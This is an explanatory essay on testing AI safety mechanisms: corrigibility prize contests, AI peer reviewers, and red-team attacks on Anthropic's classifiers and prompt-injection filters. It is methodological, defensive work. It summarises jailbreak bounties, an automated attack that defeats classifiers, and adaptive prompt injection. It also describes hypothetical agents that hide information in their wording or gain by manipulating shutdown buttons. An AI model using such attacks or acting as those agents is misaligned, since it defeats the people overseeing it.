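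Another group of proposals rewarded answers that helped a second AI with some task, on the theory that true answers are the most useful. A dishonest model could exploit this by hiding information in its choice of words. Some entrants prevented this by restricting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other. To break these versions, ARC had to suppose that the model could hide information in claims nobody could check, such as claims about the far side of the moon. ARC regarded this as a substantial extra assumption and awarded these versions prizes.

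A prize therefore meant that a proposal had survived the counterexamples on the list, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) often had another counterexample ready. The contest had offered up to $50,000 for a promising idea that was new to ARC or that could only be defeated with a new idea, but no prize exceeded $20,000. ARC was surprised by how many entrants arrived at the same approaches, most of which it had already considered, so the 197 entries contained far fewer distinct ideas. It also admitted that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, applied slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest, and had no time to correct mistakes.

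The AI Alignment Awards, whose results appeared in 2023, asked for work on corrigibility and on goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system pursues a different goal from the intended one. They received 118 submissions. Four judges assessed entries in the first round and three in the second. The organisers awarded $66,000 in all, with seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Thornley won the largest prize, for theorems about the shutdown problem and a proposal to give agents incomplete preferences. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for the impossibility proof about indifference to shutdown. Nate Soares, one of the judges, expected the proof to be useful for analysing other people's proposals.

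The judges published comments on each winner, some of them frank. John Wentworth wrote that one $11,000 winner's proposal was not particularly promising, as its author recognised, but that it showed an unusually strong grasp of the problem. Most comments were only a few sentences long, so readers can't tell whether anyone checked the proofs. The organisers dealt openly with one conflict of interest. Ethan Perez advised the project and was also on a winning team, so they divided that team's money among its other members. Soares judged theorems that generalised results from his own 2015 paper, which made him well qualified to assess them but less likely to question how the problem was set up.

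Both contests paid mainly for new proposals, and the organisers did most of the work of finding counterexamples. Someone with a single mechanism to test should instead keep the proposal unchanged and pay outsiders for counterexamples. Judging would be easier, because checking a claimed counterexample usually takes much less work than assessing a research idea. The organiser should also pay a little for written accounts of serious attempts that failed. If nobody claims the prize, those accounts are the only way to tell how many people tried.

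### What AI reviewers catch

AI reviewers are cheap enough to use on every draft. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI systems on 357 errors planted in 30 recent preprints on astrophysics and machine learning. The best caught 71% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 81% in the machine-learning papers. Results depended heavily on the model and the instructions. Given the same one-sentence request, three leading models caught 11%, 44% and 64% of the errors in the machine-learning papers. Detailed instructions raised one coding agent's rate on those papers from 34% to 73%, with no change to its model or tools.

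A low score may therefore result from a weak model or a careless prompt. That could be why *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) was much more negative, concluding that AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had never received.

Mathematical objections need particular care. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave the systems papers with no planted errors, the leading ones still raised mathematical objections, and the adjudicators judged 30% of these false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The benchmark's planted mathematical errors were local, such as a flipped sign or a missing factor. The flaw in Harms's formula appears only when someone works out what an optimiser would do, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model can find such a flaw. Reviewers will probably get more from a model if they ask it for a policy that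 outscores the intended one in a small world, because they can check its answer with arithmetic.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting text. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged their absence. A paper on a safety mechanism can similarly omit a threat model or an attack on the undefended model. A reviewer who uses AI should therefore check what evidence the paper gives for each entry on the claim sheet.

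In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found no additional errors, while pooling different general-purpose models raised the total to 91. The best single model cost about 30 cents a paper, and a specialised service called Refine.ink cost about $50. Refine.ink found only 57 errors, but more of them were ones the best model had missed than was true of any other system. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which are likely to increase as more systems are pooled.

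AAAI, a large AI conference, tried AI reviews on all 22,977 papers that went to full review for its 2026 meeting. The Alignment Journal reports that survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, including finding technical errors, but worse for exaggerating minor issues and making technical errors of their own. Nearly half of the reviewers thought the AI had caught things that humans would struggle to catch, and about as many thought it had missed things humans would catch. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation.

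Human reviewers should write their own report before they see the AI's. Otherwise they may anchor on it, checking the points it raises and no longer looking for others. The Alignment Journal plans to withhold AI reports until reviewers have submitted theirs, and accepts that this will sometimes waste time. The Unjournal's *Research candidates for evaluation*, a tool for choosing which papers deserve an outside evaluation, has a mode that hides existing scores until the user has rated each paper. AI can safely be used earlier if it comments on the review instead of the paper. In a 2025 experiment at ICLR, an AI system privately pointed out vague or mistaken comments in more than 20,000 reviews. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time.

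### When author and reviewer use similar models

An AI review is weaker evidence if the author has already used a similar model to write or check the work. The remaining flaws are mostly ones that such models miss, so a second model with the same blind spots will find few of them.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI Security Institute, considers a future in which AI agents do most alignment research and people use the results to judge whether the next model is safe. It argues that agents with the same weights, training data and training process will tend to make the same mistakes. If ten papers by such agents all depend on one unexamined assumption about how models behave, anyone who treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident, even if each paper is sound on its own terms.

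Developers reward models for work that people approve of, so the errors that survive training tend to be ones that people don't notice. Models may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.

These are arguments, and the size of the effect is unknown. Litvak's pooled result is some evidence against the most pessimistic version, because different models caught different errors. But neither Litvak nor Zubeldia and colleagues tested errors that a model had already checked for and missed, which are the ones a reviewer will face. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports encouraging results for AI-run research on ten known problems, but warns that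 they may not extend to open-ended work that is hard to supervise.

Authors should disclose which models they used and for what, and reviewers should use models from other developers. A person should still decide whether the definitions capture the property that matters, since a mistake there can pass every later check.

### Recording a confirmed flaw

If only the person who found a flaw understands it, the flaw will probably reappear in someone else's proposal. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of AI-assisted peer review, notes that authors' comments on retracted papers are often too vague to verify. A useful record of a flaw lets a stranger reproduce the failure without contacting anyone. The table shows a possible record for Harms's formula, using the small world with two sets of values.

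| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Claim refuted | An agent that maximises the formula keeps its principal in control |
| Version | The 2024 definition of power, in the simplified form of November 2025 |
| Counterexample | Two equally likely sets of values and three outcomes, one of them worth −100 under both |
| Result | The ruining policy scores 50.5 and obedience scores 0.5 |
| How to check | Average the four combinations of values by hand |
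| Cause | The formula subtracts a measure of value, so the agent gains by lowering it |
| Repairs tried | Without the second term, obedience wins here, but the agent may seek power when instructions are ambiguous. Redrawing the values fails once more outcomes are available |
| Work that depends on it | The 2025 training plan by Potham and Harms, which cites the 2024 measure |

For a trained model, the record should also include the details that any attack report should disclose, such as the settings and the number of attempts. If a working attack could do real harm, the finder can publish the result and the type of attack at once, but give the exact text only to the developer and a second reviewer, who confirms that it works. The public record should include the date when the exact text will be published, or the reason for keeping it private.

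The author should put a link to the record at the top of the original paper or post, where new readers will see it, and tell anyone known to be building on the work. If the author disputes the flaw, the reply should appear next to the record, along with a decision by someone who has compared both with the claim sheet. If the author narrows the claim, they should keep the old version visible and mark it as refuted, so that nobody cites the counterexample against a claim it doesn't affect or relies on a guarantee that no longer exists.

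Each confirmed counterexample should also join a permanent set of tests, as in ARC's contest. For a formula, this means recalculating the scores after every change. Retesting a model requires repeating the whole search that found the attack, because developers can easily train a model to refuse one recorded prompt without fixing the underlying weakness.

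## Deciding whether a mechanism has been tested enough

One valid counterexample refutes a general claim, however little testing came before it. It is harder to decide how much confidence to place in a mechanism that has survived every attempt to break it. There is no agreed standard, but past evaluations that went wrong suggest what a minimum should include. If reviewers have skipped part of that minimum, they should conclude that the mechanism has not been tested enough to tell whether it works.

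### Minimum standards

For a formal objective, reviewers need all of the following before they can report that they found no counterexample:

- A small worked example meets every assumption at once, so the guarantee applies to something.
- Someone other than the author has derived the highest-scoring policy in several small worlds. One should contain an outcome that everybody hates, one should let the agent build a successor, and one should have a button that fails.
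- Reviewers have rerun every published counterexample to similar proposals.
- If the promise rests on a proof, an outsider has checked each step and has looked for an unacceptable system that meets the definitions.
- The proposer has said which assumptions a real system could meet and how others could check.

Other evidence only adds confidence. A machine-checked proof rules out errors in the reasoning but not in the definitions, and a simulation covers only the worlds that someone thought to simulate. Years of public exposure are weak evidence unless people were trying to break the formula. Even when they are trying, a flaw can go unfound for years, as it did for eleven years in the cryptographic scheme SIKE.

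The minimum for a trained model or a safeguard is different:

- Reviewers have reproduced the author's result, and their own attack beats the undefended model.
- Someone who gains nothing from a pass has attacked the defence with full knowledge of its design, and has spent at least the budget on the claim sheet.
- The attackers have tried at least two kinds of attack, since one search can stall where another succeeds.
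- People have checked a sample of the judge's decisions, both successes and failures.
- The defence stayed within its permitted loss of usefulness during the same tests.
- The tested system was the one that users will get, including the software around the classifier.

Several kinds of evidence add a little confidence in a defence but cannot replace an informed attack: a good score on a static benchmark, a bounty that nobody wins, a year of use without a known incident, and a convincing explanation of why the defence works.

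### The claim and the harm

How much testing is enough depends on what the proposer claims. Fifty amateurs with an evening each could adequately test a claim that a filter stops amateurs for an evening, but their attempts would provide almost no evidence about whether it stops experts.

How much testing is enough also depends on the damage a false claim would do. Suppose there is still a 5% chance that the claim is false, and another round of testing would cost $50,000. If a false claim would do $10,000 of damage, the expected damage is only $500, so the extra round would waste money. If it would do $1 billion of damage, the extra round is worth twice its price even if it lowers the chance of a false claim by only 0.01 percentage points.

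The damage from a break should be measured by how much it adds to what attackers can already do. Anthropic published a draft scale in 2026 that grades jailbreaks for cyberattacks from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can get it. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software, would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

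### Two years of attacks on one safeguard

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have a long public record of tests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation, which preceded Cunningham and colleagues' system. One classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's output. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

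Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. None got answers to all ten questions, though nine got answers to more than six. One report seemed to succeed, but Anthropic traced the result to a fault in the surrounding software. The classifier had flagged an answer, but the software still let through up to 128 tokens, which a criminal would also have received.

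Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the goal was a universal jailbreak, since one that worked on only some questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose that goal because making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is only 0.6%. The attacker can retry a failed step with a different jailbreak, though, so the real protection is probably weaker. The universal standard suits weapons that take many steps but not harms that need only one good answer, such as a working exploit for a particular program.

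The bounty also tested a system that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then trained a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and did well against automated attacks, but they cautioned that human attackers had not yet targeted it.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of the mechanism that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. No one defeated it in the first five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with one that was borderline universal. In its January 2026 summary, Anthropic attributes the universal jailbreak to a bug bounty, although the original bounty produced none.

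The table adds the later tests. From the third row on, effort is measured in queries to the system, because Cunningham and colleagues report total hours only for the final version.

| Test | Effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty on the prototype | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | 0 |
| Public demonstration | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | 1 |
| Later bounty, first-generation design | 695,000 queries | 4 |
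| Single classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 226,000 queries | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 queries | 0 in the bounty, some by outside experts |
| Final version, January 2026 | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | 0 |

The final version had one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, the lowest rate of the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared. The first-generation design had 13 in 695,000. If both were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the final version would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so the counts alone are only weak evidence that the final version is harder to break.

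In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which describes an automated attack that needs to see only whether the system blocks an input. The attack produced a universal jailbreak against Constitutional Classifiers with 660,000 queries, which cost about $330. On harmful questions not used to develop the attack, the jailbreak raised the average score for technical detail from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with some basic prompting. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met the standard in its bounty.

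Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, also relies on classifiers, in this case to block help with cyberattacks. Within days, Amazon researchers reported a way past them, and the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and a retrained classifier now blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 at the end of June.

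Eduard Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic rejected another claimed jailbreak of Fable 5. The company said some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only public information. The two sides could have settled the dispute more easily if they had agreed beforehand on what counted as a jailbreak.

In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for the next version, Fable 5.1. How reassuring that is depends on how hard people had looked for one.

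### What attacker-hours can support

The $3/n$ rule for failed attacks also works for hours spent attacking. If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate and find none in $T$ hours, the upper bound on that rate is about $3/T$ per hour, or about one per thousand hours when $T$ is 3,000. Sharma and colleagues' 90% interval for the time spent is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, which would put the bound between 0.9 and 0.4 per thousand hours. They warn that their estimate relies on self-reported hours and may be too high. If so, the bound is too low. For the final version, 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak give a weaker bound of 1.7 per thousand hours.

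Even a rate of one break per thousand hours is dangerous for a popular product, because the product attracts so many attackers. The public demonstration drew 3,700 hours of attacks in a week. At one break per thousand hours, participants would have found three or four universal jailbreaks. They found one, so the demonstration didn't contradict the bound.

The bound also applies only to attackers like those in the test. If 2,970 of the 3,000 hours came from people who would never succeed, and 30 came from experts who need 30 hours on average, there would still be a 37% chance that nobody succeeded. Yet an expert working full-time would typically succeed within a week. This scenario is plausible, because the finders of the four universal jailbreaks in the later bounty on the first-generation design reported taking an average of 27 hours. That average leaves out everyone who failed, so it can't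 be used to estimate how often attackers succeed per hour of effort, but it shows that a successful attack can take days instead of months.

The calculation also assumes that attackers don't improve. In the demonstration, all four people who finished did so in the last two of seven days. If the success rate were constant and effort were equal each day, that would happen less than 1% of the time. Effort may not have been equal, since Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day. But participants also had to work through the questions in order, and an automatic grader told them whether each answer was good enough, so their later hours built on the earlier ones.

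Automation makes attacker-hours a poor measure of how thoroughly a mechanism has been tested. The Institute's attack took months to develop but takes almost no human time to run. Reviewers who report attacker-hours should therefore also state who the attackers were, what they could win and which tools they had.

### How strict to be

Nasr and colleagues take the strict view that a defence "cannot be considered robust" if any adaptive version of their attack loop beats it. A good reason for this view is that once one attack succeeds, later attackers may only need to copy it. Some defences also don't seem to change how attackers have to work. When Nasr and colleagues tested defences that add instructions to the prompt, the same kinds of attack succeeded with and without the defence.

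Others think a defence is worth having if attackers need more time, skill or money to get past it. Anthropic considers full robustness probably impossible and says that its classifiers increase the resources a jailbreak requires. The AI Security Institute's experience supports this, as it found the model's own refusals much easier to get past than the classifiers, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce its attack, even with help. The Institute also notes that Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets.

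A further objection to the strict view is practical, since many researchers can't afford a full adaptive test. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its first bounty. By contrast, the LaunchSafe team that tested Progent used a single graphics processor, left out the benchmark's travel tasks because they took too much computing, and did not try a gradient attack. If journals accepted only defences that had survived months of expert attack, small research groups would struggle to publish any.

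The disagreement depends largely on whether every attacker has to pay the full cost. The Institute withheld its code and some details of its method, so for now a criminal would have to repeat much of the development. If someone published a working version, the cost could fall to a few hundred dollars. Delay is also more valuable if the defender uses the time to respond. An attack that needs 660,000 queries is conspicuous, and the Institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many queries. Anthropic deliberately left its classifiers unchanged throughout the week-long demonstration, but in real use it could have updated them or investigated the accounts.

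The strict standard seems right for calling a defence "robust". A developer can still claim that a defence makes attacks harder, but that claim needs testing too. The easiest known attack gives only an upper limit on the effort needed to break the defence, because an easier one may exist. Reviewers should also measure the effort needed to break the undefended model. A researcher with little money can make a narrower claim, for example that a filter withstood 500 queries from a named attacking model.

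### Four model verdicts

In their verdict, reviewers should name the version and the claim, describe the strongest test, and say what remains untested. They should avoid the words "safe" and "passed". When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release", which combines a test result with a decision about acceptable risk. Reviewers should report the result and leave the decision to whoever is responsible for the release.

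For utility indifference, in the version that Soares and colleagues analysed in 2015, a suitable verdict would be:

> This formula has been refuted as a solution to the five requirements of 2015. The agent gives up no normal value to make a button press more or less likely, and the proof of this is correct. But the agent gains by arranging a press after bad luck, and it will not give up even a tiny amount of value to keep its successors obedient. The formula needs no further testing against these requirements. Versions that calculate the correction differently need to be judged separately.

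For the formula in *CAST*:

The 2024 definition of power has been refuted. In a simplified form of it, an agent scores higher by ruining the world than by obeying, and the author accepts this. The verdict doesn't extend beyond the formula to the broader proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only goal. Nobody has shown that any of the suggested repairs works.

PIGuard can stand for the filters that adaptive attacks have broken:

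The PIGuard filter is not robust against an attacker who adapts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, no static attack got past PIGuard, but 71% of adaptive attacks did, compared with 100% when there was no defence. A stronger attack might succeed more often. The agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard and 74% without it. The filter may still help against people who reuse known attacks, if users can accept that the agent completes fewer tasks.

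For Progent:

> Progent is promising but has not been adequately tested. With one small model as the agent, it cut the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. A hand-written adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, but the testers did not measure its success rate against the undefended agent. They also did not try optimised attacks or attacks that use only permitted actions. The testers work for a company that builds similar defences.

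PIGuard failed a specific test that can be named in its verdict, whereas Progent has not yet faced a strong test. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* mentions two other pieces of evidence on Progent. Its developers ran their own adaptive attacks, with GPT-4o as the agent, and these succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. That agrees with the LaunchSafe result, but it is not independent evidence. Another group tested Progent on a benchmark called AgentDyn and found that it had trouble assigning permissions and blocked too much in realistic tasks, so a fuller verdict would also have to cover usefulness.

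The LaunchSafe team proposes a stronger test using the full AgentDojo benchmark, which has 97 tasks and 629 combinations of task and attack, far more than the team used. An attacker who knows the rules would optimise the injected text, try to disguise where data came from, try to persuade users to approve harmful actions, and look for indirect leaks. The testers would also count how often the defence asks for approval.

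### When to reopen a verdict

A new base model is the most common reason to test a safeguard again. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it opened a new bounty for the classifiers guarding that model. Retesting is even more necessary for the final version of Constitutional Classifiers, because its probe reads the guarded model's internal activity, which differs between models.

A better model can also make an old jailbreak more dangerous. Disguising a request usually makes the answer worse. Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but 49% and 32.3% when Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises that attackers had used. A more capable model would probably keep more of its ability under the same disguise, so a jailbreak that used to produce useless answers could produce useful ones, even if the filter were no easier to fool.

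A safeguard also needs a new adaptive test after it changes, even if the change is welcome. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut the number of biology queries sent to a less capable model by about 85%. This greatly helps doctors and students, but earlier attacks tested the stricter version, so the updated one needs its own test. A repair needs an adaptive test too, because blocking a reported technique 99% of the time is a static result, and the person who found the technique may be able to adapt it.

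When someone finds a stronger attack, developers should reconsider whether every defence of the same kind has been tested enough. The Institute's method also broke OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, so a company with a similar filter shouldn't wait for someone to attack its own before reassessing it. The same applies to formulas. Harms's correction gave anyone whose objective subtracts a measure of value a reason to recalculate what an optimiser would do with that objective.

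A verdict can become wrong when its assumptions change, even if the mechanism stays the same. Someone might publish the model's weights, a company might stop monitoring repeated attempts, or an agent that could only read email might gain the ability to send money. A change can also make a known break less serious, for example if other tools become able to find the same software flaw. Reviewers should list the assumptions that, if changed, would require a new review, and name someone to monitor them. Outsiders also need a way to report problems, such as Anthropic's standing bounty for universal jailbreaks of its deployed classifiers.

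A refutation should be harder to reopen. Reviewers should reopen one if somebody finds a mistake in the counterexample or the proposer changes the claim, but not just because a second test doesn't reproduce the break.
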